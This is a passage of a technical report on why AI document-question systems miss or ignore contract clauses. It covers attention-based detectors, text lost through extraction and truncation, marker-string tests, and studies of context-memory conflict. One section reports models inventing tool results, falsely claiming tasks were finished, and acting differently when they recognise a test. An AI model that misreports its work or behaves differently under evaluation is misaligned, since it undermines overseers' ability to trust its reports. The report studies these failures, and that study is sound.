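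The direction also depended on the type of question. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from the same type of question reproduced 57% of the effect, while one learned from questions about colours reproduced only 9%. A detector based on such a direction would probably need recalibrating for contracts.

In another test, Shih and colleagues used questions about states and countries. A direction learned from one group identified high-authority wording in the other almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.995. But swapping values along that direction changed the share of answers that followed the context by at most four percentage points. These swaps changed one layer at a time, and changing several layers might have had a larger effect, as it did in the colour test. Still, a detector can read information accurately from hidden states even if that information has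 little effect on the answer.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording a question, which doesn't change the document's authority, could greatly change how often the same model relied on memory instead of the document. A direction or set of heads that explains this choice for one wording may therefore explain much less of it for another.

### Access and transfer between models

All these methods need attention weights or hidden states, and an ordinary commercial API returns neither. A company could run the detectors on an open model on its own computers, or a vendor could run them and report a score. The studies described so far used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the much larger models many companies use.

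Most detectors also need new training for each model. Lookback Lens needs 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples. Chuang and colleagues had to fit a mapping from Llama-2-13B's 1,600 attention heads to Llama-2-7B's 1,024 before they could apply a detector trained on the smaller model to the larger one. The transferred detector's AUC on question answering was 0.81, compared with 0.93 for a detector trained directly on the larger model.

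Models from different families are harder to match. Reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change what the layer computes, provided the weights that combine their outputs are reordered too, so head 13 in one model need not resemble head 13 in another. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same invented token, the correlation between heads in matching positions was only 0.04.

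Their own detector, LEMON, learns patterns that don't depend on how a model orders its attention heads. It represents tokens as points in a network whose links record how strongly each token attends to others. The team tested LEMON on models it hadn't been trained on, using 16 models and six datasets in all. It beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 AUC points and added less than 8% overhead to generating an answer. LEMON could remove the need to label new examples for every model, but it still requires access to the attention weights.

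Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON to detect hallucinations and harmful responses, so it has the same limitation as Lookback Lens and ReDeEP in case D. Training a detector of document use requires examples labeled by whether the model used the document. Yu and colleagues call for experiments that force a model to rely on either the document or its memory, which would provide such labels.

Altered contracts could also provide labels. A company running its own open model could change the notice period in a few hundred contracts and record which answers changed to match. It could then test whether a detector can pick out the answers that depended on the clause, using only the runs on the original contracts. The labels would be imperfect, since a model may behave differently when the clause contradicts what it would otherwise predict. But they would measure whether the model used the clause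 much more directly than a judge's verdict on whether the contract supports the answer.

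## Checking what text reached the model

All the tests so far assume that the clause was in the model's input. In case A it wasn't, because the software removed page 34 before passing the text to the model. Changing the clause in the file therefore has no effect on the answer, and a detector would find no trace of the clause in the model's hidden states. An engineer would therefore first check whether the whole document reached the model.

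Checking whether text reached the model requires no theory of how the model works, and most of the checks work on closed models. They can also distinguish case A from case B, which look the same to a judge and in an alteration test. The model can only use text that reached it, but these checks don't show whether it did use that text.

### Where a file can lose text

When a model is given a Word file, a program called an extractor usually pulls out the text and passes it to the model. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, estimates that extraction costs about a hundredth as much as turning each page into an image for a model to read. But an extractor can skip parts of a page, and it may get nothing from a scanned page with no text layer.

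A RAG system then splits the text into passages for its search to choose from. The search typically compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what each passage is about. The model that computes the embeddings has its own input limit. One popular open model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, ignores everything after the first 256 tokens by default. If a 600-token passage states the notice period near the end, a search for the notice period may miss the passage even though its full text is in the collection.

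Agents open files with tools, and a tool may return only part of a file, such as the first 2,000 lines. The agent has to request the rest, and it may not do so unless the output shows that there is more.

Text can also be lost in long conversations. *The Context Window*, part of a faun.dev course for developers, points out that every earlier turn and any tool definitions take up room in the window. A contract that fitted when the user uploaded it may no longer fit an hour later, and it will be among the first text to be dropped because it is among the oldest. Some products instead replace the early part of a session with a summary, a step called compaction, which can lose details such as the 45 days if the summary mentions only "standard termination terms".

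Systems that store notes from one session for use in later ones can fail in similar ways. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traced errors on a set of long conversations to the earliest stage that had failed, whether that was writing the notes, retrieving them or composing the answer. When the conversation contained the answer, 63.8% of the errors arose at retrieval, where the search missed the stored evidence or gave it too little priority. Errors in which the system gave an answer that the conversation did not contain arose at writing in 97.7% of cases, because unsupported or overgeneralised claims had entered the notes.

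The same tracing works for the contract if the system keeps logs. Someone can search for the 45-day clause in the original file, the extracted text, the stored passages, the passages the search returned, and finally the full input to the model. The first place where the clause is missing shows which step lost it.

### Errors and silent cuts

When a text is too long, software can reject the request or shorten the text. A rejection is easy to notice because the user gets no answer.

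When a request is too long, Cohere's automatic setting keeps the last few messages and returns an error if they don't fit alongside a single document. Otherwise it drops passages, so a request with ten contracts could succeed with most of the text missing.

When a conversation is too long for the model's context window, Ollama drops the oldest messages without returning an error, according to faun.dev's *Silent Truncation*. It keeps the system messages (the developer's standing instructions) where it can and runs the model on what is left. It writes a notice to the server's log, so someone who sees only the answer won't see it. The course is inconsistent about whether the notice appears in the log by default. Its text describes a debugging message, but its sample line is marked as a warning.

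One such log line appears in giocomai's bug report, *Users not warned when input is longer than supported context*. Ollama cut a prompt of 8,923 tokens to 2,048, the default limit at the time, so 77% of the text never reached the model. The default now depends on the computer's graphics memory. It is 4,000 tokens for machines with less than 24 GiB, 32,000 for those with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 for those with more. The same model could therefore receive the whole contract on one computer and only part of it on another. The `ollama ps` command lists the context window allocated to each running model.

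The default context length depends on the software as well as the hardware. Docker's *Configuration options* lists a default of 4,096 tokens when its Model Runner uses the llama.cpp engine, and the model's full trained length when it uses vLLM.

In 2025, OpenAI's Responses API and Anthropic's API rejected prompts longer than the context window by default. Developers using OpenAI's API could turn on automatic truncation, which dropped earlier parts of the conversation instead. Vendors change these rules, but a developer can check the current one by sending a request that is certain to be too long.

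Chat products are harder to check because their users generally have no log or token count to consult. Li notes that the major chat assistants don't document how they extract text from uploaded files.

### What extractors leave out of Office files

A document can lose text before it reaches the model, even when the context window has plenty of room. A Word file is a ZIP archive that stores the body text in one file and the headers, footers and footnotes in others, which Word combines on the page. An extractor that opens only the body file leaves out the rest. If a contract has a footnote extending the notice period to 60 days for some orders, the model won't receive that footnote, although a lawyer reading the contract in Word will see it.

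Li tested ten widely used open-source extractors on files that had a unique string in each kind of place that can hold text, then searched each extractor's output for the strings. In 31 kinds of place, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees in the normal view. In 12 of these, eight of them in Word files, an extractor dropped visible text. In the other 19, an extractor passed on hidden text.

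| Extractor for Word files | Kinds of visible text dropped | Kinds of hidden text passed on |
|---|---|---|
| python-docx | 6 | 1 |
| unstructured | 6 | 1 |
| Docling | 4 | 1 |
| docx2python | 4 | 2 |
| markitdown | 3 | 2 |
| Apache Tika/POI | 1 | 3 |

Tika/POI dropped the smallest amount of visible text but passed on the largest amount of hidden text, so choosing the extractor that extracts the most text solves only part of the problem.

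Li examined 1,000 Word files from a collection of government documents and from national open-data portals to see how common the affected features are. Footers with text appeared in 56% of the files, headers in 24%, footnotes in 13% and text boxes in 12%. How often this text is lost also depends on the extractor. Many footers contain only routine text, so losing them does no harm. Footnotes are less common but more likely to contain an exception that changes an answer.

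In October 2026, Li then gave eight products, ten times each, a manual whose footer stated a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. Gemini, GitHub Copilot CLI, Codex and Antigravity left the limit out of their answers all ten times, and Claude's chat assistant left it out six times. ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code always included it. The test used very few documents, so these figures don't estimate how often the products lose text in general. Li also asked the chat assistants only to "Summarize this file", and a summary can omit a limit that the model did read.

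A controlled experiment gives better evidence of the cause. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the text that markitdown had extracted from the manual and asked for the maximum pressure. In all ten trials, all three models answered that it was not stated. When the maximum pressure was in the body text instead, they answered 80 psi every time. Their "not stated" answers were correct for the text they had received, so a more capable model would probably have given the same answer.

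Products from one vendor can differ widely for the same reason. Li also made files that exploited hidden text, number formats and the order of text on a slide. Across all five types of file, Claude's chat assistant gave a misleading answer in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%. Claude Code often unpacked the archive and inspected its parts, which reveals text that a standard extractor skips.

Some of these files lost no words. One spreadsheet stored a total of 1,000,000 but displayed it as $1,000 because its number format divided the value by a thousand. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors passed on the stored value. Of 917 real spreadsheets, 7% contained formats that materially change a displayed value. On one slide, three text boxes together read "Contractor indemnifies Client", but they were stored in reverse order, so an extractor that follows the stored order produces "Client indemnifies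 Contractor", which makes the client liable.

Li's remedy is a program called Prism, which applies the Office format's display rules to work out what a person would see. Where the rules don't determine the layout, Prism renders the document with more than one program and has a model read the images. It can replace an extractor, or compare an extractor's output with the visible text and report the differences. Applying the rules takes about half a millisecond per document, but rendering takes about 12 seconds.

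Prism recovered all ten kinds of visible text in the Word test files. Li also made 28 new files that used the same tricks with different content. The three models gave misleading answers in all 84 cases when given markitdown's text, and in none when given Prism's. Li designed Prism to handle these tricks, so these results don't show how well it would handle other faults. Prism's fast part doesn't yet read chart text or print headers in spreadsheets, and PowerPoint files usually need the slow part. The comparison flagged five of the 193 ordinary files Li ran it on, and some of those five had real discrepancies.

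A company without Prism could convert the contract to PDF before uploading it. The conversion puts headers and footnotes on the page with the rest of the text, but PDF extractors can also produce text that differs from the visible page.

### Comparing token counts

Many APIs report how many input tokens they processed. A company can count the tokens in its request, including the instructions, earlier messages and tool definitions, and compare the two numbers.

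Suppose a program sends the 40-page contract, which it counts as 120,000 tokens, and the service reports 32,768. By these counts, the service processed about 27% of the text and missed 87,232 tokens. Different tokenisers can produce different counts for the same text, but they would hardly differ by a factor of 3.7. The reported count is also exactly 2¹⁵, a common context window size, and is consistent with Ollama's 32,000-token default. The software has almost certainly cut the text to fit the window.

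The token count doesn't show which pages are missing. At 3,000 tokens a page, about 11 of the 40 remain. If the software kept the beginning, the model received pages 1 to 11, without the notice clause. If it dropped the oldest text, the model received roughly pages 30 to 40, which include the 45-day figure but may not include the definition on page 2 that establishes whether "days" means working days. If it dropped passages by relevance, the remaining text could come from anywhere in the contract.

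The company could raise the limit to 131,072 tokens, which would leave 11,072 for the instructions, the question and the reply. It should then send the request again and check that the reported count has risen to about 120,000. If the company runs the model on its own computers, the larger window may require more memory.

Matching token counts are weaker evidence that all the text reached the model than a large shortfall is that some was lost. A service could count the tokens before it trims them. If an extractor drops the footnotes before anyone counts, the counts will still match, so the company also has to compare the extracted text with the original pages. A low count can be a false alarm, because some services report reused, or cached, text separately. In a RAG system, a low count is normal because the search selects only a few passages, and the useful record is the list of passages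 it sent.

### Planting marker strings

A user without access to counts or logs can test a product with marker strings, as Li did with the extractors. The user copies the contract and adds random strings, such as "KX7-PLUM-41", at the beginning, at the end and at several points between, as well as in a header, a footer, a footnote and a table. The user then uploads the copy in the usual way and asks the model to list every string of that form.

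The strings should be random because a model that receives "MARKER-1" and "MARKER-3" could report "MARKER-2" even if it never received it. They should go into the original file rather than the extracted text, or the test will miss any text lost during extraction. The pattern of missing strings suggests where to look for the cause.

| Strings the model lists | Likely cause of the loss |
|---|---|
| Those in the body, but none in headers, footers or footnotes | The extractor read only the body text |
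| Only those near the beginning | The software cut the end, or a tool read only the first part |
| Only those near the end | The software dropped the oldest text |
| A few from scattered places | A search selected some passages |
| None | The file didn't arrive, or a summary replaced it |

A string the model fails to list is weaker evidence than one it lists. The extractor may have altered the string, or the model may have received it and overlooked it, as in case B. Asking about a specific clause in a new conversation can help tell these apart. Searching the logged input settles which happened, because the search doesn't depend on the model finding anything.

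RAG systems need a different version of the test, because a request to list the strings makes the system search for the strings, and it may retrieve passages it would never retrieve for a question about notice. The test should put the string inside the notice clause and ask the real question. If the logs show the string in the passages sent to the model, the clause reached the model for that question.

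If the model lists a string, that part of the file reached it, but this doesn't show that the model uses that part to answer other questions. A question about the notice period doesn't tell the model exactly what to look for, as the request for strings does, and the model may still answer "30 days" from its training when its input contains both the string and the clause. Accuracy can also fall when the input is long, even if all of it arrived. If the model returns the string placed next to the clause, the company can rule out a missing page 34, but it still needs an alteration test to find out whether the clause affects the answer.

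The result also applies only to the spot where the string was placed. The footnote beneath the same clause could still be missing, and the model would still return a string placed on Li's indemnity slide even though the parties had switched places.

### Page counts and completeness flags

People run marker-string tests only occasionally, but software can check every request. It can record how many pages the file has, how many yielded text, the token count before and after trimming, and whether it left anything out. A tool that reads files can report "lines 1 to 2,000 of 5,400" instead of returning 2,000 lines with no comment. If the numbers don't match, the system can stop and show an error instead of silently dropping text.

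These figures should come from the software. A model asked for the page count may find "Page 1 of 40" on the first page and answer 40, even if it received only 11 pages.

The software can also give these figures to the model. If the input begins with "This file has 40 pages; the text below covers pages 30 to 40", the model can warn the user that the first 29 pages are missing. The software has to add this line after trimming the text, or the trimming may remove it.

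### Whether models admit that text is missing

These checks would be less necessary if the model noticed a missing page and reported it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes tests of a related behaviour, which it calls input hallucination, using two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for it. In the other, the user mentions an attachment that isn't there, leaves a blank in a template, or refers to an earlier conversation that never took place. The model passes if it points out what is missing and fails if it makes something up.

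Mythos Preview had the lowest failure rate of the Claude models compared on both sets. Earlier models often wrote out an invented tool call and result, as if a program had run. Mythos Preview consistently responded that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command for the user to run.

Anthropic chose the prompts because an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to fail on them. This inflates Opus 4.6's failure rate and makes its successor's improvement look larger than it would on ordinary requests. The results are better evidence of how the models rank than of how often users will encounter the problem.

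Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reported a different test in September. Another model ran about 4,100 sessions that probed Mythos 5.1 in simulated situations, and a judge model scored the transcripts. In this test, input hallucination meant inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous Claude models. It was also less likely to claim it had finished a task when it hadn't.

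Inventions seem to be becoming less common. In June, Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, though that covered hallucination in general. However, the tests' scores aren't directly comparable. The September definition includes misreading a file that did arrive, which is closer to case B than to case A. The judge also scored every transcript for input hallucination, even those where it was unlikely to occur, so the average is useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic lists long sessions among the audit's possible blind spots and notes that compaction can change how a model acts.

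A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures, in which a model's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices in 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so the audit could make a model look more or less careful than it is in ordinary use.

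Case A is harder for the model to detect than a missing attachment. If a user writes "see the attached contract" and attaches nothing, the model can tell from the message that something is missing. But if the software removes 29 pages from the middle of a conversation's history, or an extractor skips the footnotes, the remaining text may look complete. In Li's experiment with the pressure limit, all three models answered "not stated". The manual did state the limit, but the text the models received didn't include it.

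Some cuts leave signs in the text. It may start in the middle of a sentence, the clause numbers may jump from 11 to 30, or the table of contents may list a termination clause that doesn't appear. These signs could lead a model to respond with a request for the missing text. That response is more likely if the user asks for the clause number and exact wording along with the notice period, because a model that never received page 34 has no wording to quote. If the model invents a quotation, a search of the original file will show that it isn't there.

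## How often models keep to memory when a document disagrees

A model can receive the complete contract and still answer as if it hadn't, as in case C, where it answers 30 days although the contract says 45. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, from May 2026, traces the disagreement to two earlier studies. By its account, models in one study kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while models in the other followed the document about 96% of the time. Both figures are less precise than they look, and much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers made the conflicting documents.

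### Swapping names in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used entity substitution in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one example, they changed a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan, but the model still answered that the US fought Germany.

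They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

*M* = *p*(original answer) / (*p*(original answer) + *p*(substitute answer))

The ratio excludes answers that match neither the original nor the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, its ratio is 20/70, or 29%.

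The paper reports a wide range, and the 47% figure doesn't appear in its text. A T5 model trained on Natural Questions returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and one trained on a set of news questions did so in up to 75%. On questions with familiar answers, this rate rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

Much of this memory came from the researchers' own fine-tuning on the same kind of questions. The ratio was 29.5% for questions in the training set but 1.5% for test questions whose answers the training set didn't contain. The training passages came from a search tool and didn't always include the answer. Longpre and colleagues found that the less relevant these passages were, the more the model later ignored what it was given. Current assistants are trained very differently, so these rates are weak evidence of how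 they behave.

The swaps also produced some odd text. Human graders judged 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. When the researchers put a name where a date or number belonged, the ratio on familiar questions was at least 83%. In such cases, a model may have processed the passage but answered from memory because the altered text made no sense.

### Writing a fluent passage that disagrees

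Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that clumsy passages explained the earlier results. They built their conflicts in four steps:

1. The model answers a question with no document and writes down the background to its answer.
2. The researchers choose a different answer, and ChatGPT writes a passage in support of it. If the model's own answer was wrong, the different answer is the true one.
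3. An entailment model checks that each passage supports its own answer.
4. The model answers again with its own background passage in the context. If its answer changes, the researchers drop the question, since the model's belief wasn't firm.

The model then receives only the conflicting passage and chooses among its remembered answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain". One passage claims that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites the French government's website as proof.

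The 96% figure matches the result for one model, ChatGPT, on one dataset, PopQA, which has questions about people, places and works. ChatGPT's memorization ratio there was 3.7% when given two conflicting passages. The other seven models ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. On StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions take several steps of reasoning, the range was 2.6% to 44.9%.

Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence that the way a conflicting document is constructed matters, because they compared two methods on the same models. Besides generated passages, they tried entity substitution, which swaps names and produced text such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Given that text, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. The models kept to memory much more with swapped names than with generated passages, and within two model families the larger model did so more than the smaller one.

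Coherence may not fully explain this, because the generated passages also contain arguments for their claims. In a separate test, researchers gave ChatGPT one passage that agreed with its memory and one that conflicted with it. ChatGPT chose the conflicting answer 57% of the time, but only 19% when the researchers shortened the conflicting passage to just the answer. Shortening the agreeing passage in the same way made almost no difference.

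That test also shows that the results depend heavily on what else is in the context. When one passage agreed with GPT-4's memory and one contradicted it, the model's memorization ratio was 65%. The ratio was still 50% when two passages contradicted its memory and one agreed. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33% when the agreeing passage came first and 83% when it came second. A RAG system could easily create this situation by retrieving both the current contract, which sets 45 days, and an expired version that set 30.

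### Real documents that correct real errors

Longpre's altered passages were false, and ChatGPT wrote Xie's conflicting passages, even those that corrected a model's mistake. People usually give a model a real document, to supply information it lacks or correct what it has wrong. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) therefore used real documents in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked models questions from six datasets with no document, kept the questions the models got wrong, and then supplied the real passage that contained the right answer. For example, when a model answered that Nikola Tesla had caught malaria in 1873, they gave it a text that identified the disease as cholera.

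The models kept their original wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They much more often misread the document and gave a new wrong answer. Llama2-7B answered correctly 77% of the time on average, kept its old answer 1.6% of the time, and gave a new wrong answer 21% of the time.

These rates may be low partly because a model's wrong answers often come from weak memories. *Three Regimes* found some support for this in Llama 4 Maverick. When the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, it followed the document on 83% of the questions it had got wrong unaided and 57% of those it had got right. A model probably remembers a customary notice period more firmly than it remembers such errors, so Kortukov's rates could understate how often a model keeps to memory in case C.

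Kortukov and colleagues call the pattern in the remaining failures parametric bias: a model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer also appeared in the document. For example, one passage said that Coldplay headlined a Super Bowl halftime show with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, and the model kept its answer of Beyoncé. When Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer, that answer appeared in the text 33% to 88% of the time, compared with 5% to 28% across all the conflicts.

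To test whether the wrong answer's presence caused the failures, the researchers added it after the passage, under the words "Unrelated text". Llama2-7B then kept its wrong answer in 12.5% of cases on Natural Questions, up from 1.4%. Masking the wrong answer where it already appeared in the passage had a smaller effect, of at most 1.8 percentage points, and mostly didn't produce more correct answers, so some of these models were apparently misinterpreting the passage as well as favouring a familiar name.

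This bias matters for contracts because a long one is likely to contain the expected figure somewhere. If the supplier has to pay invoices within 30 days, a model that expects 30 days' notice can find "30 days" in the text. A short test passage that mentions only the altered figure would not reveal this failure.

### Five models from 2025 and 2026

*Three Regimes* tested more recent models on 450 PopQA questions, in 9,970 calls. The document was a single sentence naming a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In one version, the model saw only this sentence and the question. In another, the prompt also included the model's earlier answer. In a third, the earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a smaller experiment on 100 questions, the prompt told the model to use its own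 knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

| Model | Document alone | Reminded of its answer | After its own earlier answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
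| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Someone who uploads a contract and asks one question matches the first column. Someone who asks about notice periods in general, gets the answer "30 days" and then pastes in the clause is closer to the third. The same model could follow the document for the first user but tend to keep to its earlier answer for the second.

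The study attributes the difference between the second and third columns to the structure of the conversation. But only the third version of the prompt mentioned a disagreement, which might have made the models more careful.

After an earlier answer, most models also resisted the document more when the fact was famous, as measured by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Claude followed the document on 95% of obscure facts and 72% of famous ones, and GPT-5.5 on 95% and 71%. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but in its results that is the rate for obscure ones.) Gemini's rate hardly changed. The number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry, a rough sign of how settled the information is, made no difference. However, nearly all the questions concerned stable facts, whereas notice periods are very common in training data and vary between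 contracts.

Instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed the document in essentially every answer the study could classify. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it only 6% to 12% of the time, so Gemini's usual compliance with the document isn't due to an inability to recall the answer.

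The last column needs some care, though, because the study sorted answers by searching for matching text, and its results for each level of fame imply that the overall rates leave out answers that matched neither name. These would be about half of the 100 answers for Gemini and about a third for Claude. Many may have been the model's own wrong answers, since no model got more than 62% of the main set of questions right unaided. DeepSeek's 53.4% has a different problem. About a quarter of its answers in that test matched neither name, so it kept its remembered answer in only about a fifth of cases.

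Text matching can also miss correct answers, because the study ignored names shorter than six characters. Some of the false sentences were hard to believe. One named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, though he died decades before the series was made. When the author removed all 60 questions on which Llama had not followed a document shown alone, the effect of fame became weaker but didn't disappear.

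The study attributes the gap between Longpre's and Xie's results to the quality of their passages. All its own documents were single assertive sentences, so it didn't test this explanation.

### Size, subject and wording

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on six types of false statement. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, partly because they could recall more facts. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the book authors in the test without help, so they had no remembered answer to give. A low rate of remembered answers can therefore mean either that a model used the document or that it had no answer to remember.

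The type of fact mattered too. On average, models gave the remembered answer for 58% of questions about a country's official language, 30% of those about capitals, and 7% of those about company founders or headquarters. Reliance on memory increased with the fame of the question's subject in 17 of the 31 models, but fame had no visible effect in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Training after the basic stage lowered the rate of remembered answers by 13 percentage points in Qwen3 but raised it by 21 in the instruction-tuned Ministral models.

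Rewording the question had a larger effect than any of these. After a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered answer when the prompt asked "What is the capital of…?" in a question-and-answer format. When the prompt instead began a sentence with "Of course, the capital of…" for the model to finish, it gave the remembered capital 95% of the time. Few people would phrase a question to a contract tool that way, and the researchers used bare text prompts, without the formatting that chat products add. Still, a researcher who had tried only one of the two wordings would have described the model as never relying on memory or almost always doing so.

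A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false claim made all 31 models follow the document more, by a median of 19 points. This agrees with Xie's finding and extends it to many more models. Length alone can also matter. Putting 128 tokens of unrelated biology text between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which one Pythia model followed the statement from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate for some Qwen3 and Ministral models by up to 39 points. A rate from a one-sentence test therefore can't be assumed to hold for a 40-page contract.

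### Language and reasoning

Most of these studies used English. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) translated PopQA and StrategyQA questions into ten languages and tested six models. When a model knew the right answer and then saw a false passage in the same language, it kept its answer 13.4% of the time on PopQA and 28.4% on StrategyQA.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models keep to memory more often when an answer depends on reasoning. The question format could account for some of the difference. A true-or-false question has only two answers, so a model that misreads the passage will often appear to have kept to its memory. On a question about a name, the same misreading would produce a third answer, which wouldn't count as keeping to memory.

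The choice of model made more difference than the language. On PopQA, the average rate at which models kept to memory ranged from 10.7% in Afrikaans to 16.4% in Chinese, and on StrategyQA it ranged from 25.1% in Turkish to 30.7% in English. On the English StrategyQA questions, Aya-Expanse-8B kept its answer 12% of the time and the largest Qwen3 model did so 51% of the time. A company with contracts in several languages has reason to test each language, but changing the model will probably affect the rate more.

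### When the user disagrees as well

A user's claim may also conflict with both the document and the model's memory. Suppose the person asking about the contract adds, "I think it's 60 days," when the clause gives 45 and the model would answer 30 from memory. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined such conflicts in 27 models, using multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic. They attributed short claims to a user, a document or both, and made each claim right or wrong.

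A regression then estimated how much each source changed the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o-mini on the common-sense questions, already knowing the answer multiplied the odds by 34, a correct claim from a document by 18, and a correct claim from the user by 12. The ratio of the user's effect to the document's was therefore about 0.66. The document had more influence than the user (a ratio below 1) in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset, but usually only slightly more, since the ratio averaged 0.9.

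Training seems to produce some of the preference between the user and the document. In the Llama family, the base models gave more weight to the user, with an average user-to-document ratio of 1.19, while the instruction-tuned versions gave more weight to the document, with a ratio of 0.85. The preference nearly vanished when the claims were more natural and referred to the details of the question. In that case, a claim's plausibility seems to have mattered more than its source.

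Most of the models were poor at telling good claims from bad. For example, they accepted a document's correct claim about 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, but kept their own correct answer only 31% of the time when the document was wrong. Against a user's false claim they kept it 41% of the time. (Whether a model ought to resist a document is a separate question.)

The study doesn't quite cover the contract example, where all three figures differ. When the user and document in the study disagreed, one of them was always right, so a model that knew the answer always found one claim that matched its memory. Li and colleagues also note that their claims were short and artificial, whereas claims from real users and documents are longer and less consistent.

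### What the rates mean for a detector

The measured rate depends on the model, the passage, the fact, the wording of the question and the earlier conversation. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* accordingly scores how persuasive a context is separately from how susceptible a model is to persuasion about an entity. A claim that a model "ignores its documents 5% of the time" is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

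A developer might train a detector of unused documents on labelled examples in which names have been swapped. Models often keep to memory on these examples because the passage makes no sense. The detector could then learn to recognise the signs of a confusing passage, and it would miss a model that overlooks a clear clause.

The other problem is how often models actually ignore the document. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the answers that ignored it and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

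| Share of answers that ignored the document | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |

A detector that looks useful on documents with swapped names could therefore waste a reviewer's time on ordinary documents, even if it works equally well on both.

The detector must also handle answers that follow neither the document nor the model's memory. Misreadings outnumbered remembered answers in Kortukov's study, and models sometimes refuse to answer. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered "unknown" 50% of the time when given irrelevant documents. Telling it to trust itself reduced this to 13%. A study that reports only a memorization ratio would leave out such answers.

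None of these studies used documents close to the length of a 40-page contract. An experiment that settled the matter for such documents would need real contracts that no model has seen in training, and could run as follows:

1. Remove the notice clause from each contract and ask the model for the notice period, to learn what it would say by default.
2. Have a lawyer rewrite the clause with a different but believable period, and change every other passage that depends on it. Make another copy in which only the number in the clause changes.
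3. Ask about the notice period with the whole contract in the context, and again with only the page that contains the clause. Use new conversations, several wordings and repeated runs.
4. Sort the answers into the clause's figure, the default figure, another figure from the contract, and no figure.

Comparing the two edited copies would show how much a crude substitution inflates the rate. Comparing the single page with the whole contract would distinguish case C from case B, since the model should still answer 30 from the single page only in case C. The lawyer could also change any unrelated "30 days" in half of the contracts to check for parametric bias.

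Measuring a low rate of neglect also takes many contracts. If the true rate is 2%, a test on 100 contracts would estimate it to within about three percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish a rare fault from one that affects one contract in twenty. With 1,000 contracts, the margin would be just under one point.

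## When a model should follow its documents

In the contract experiment at the end of the last section, every answer of 30 days would count as a failure, because none of the contracts sets that period. But if the company uploaded an expired contract by mistake, or a typing error turned 45 days into 450, a model that repeated the figure without comment would pass the test and mislead the company. Researchers disagree about whether a model should ever depart from a document, and their position affects which answers they count as errors.

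### The case for strict grounding

Strict grounding is the view that a model must report what is in the source, even if it is wrong, because the user chose that source. For example, if a model replaces a strange notice period in a supplier's contract with a more plausible one, a lawyer relying on the model to check for mistakes won't see the original term, so the company can't object to it or ask the supplier to correct it.

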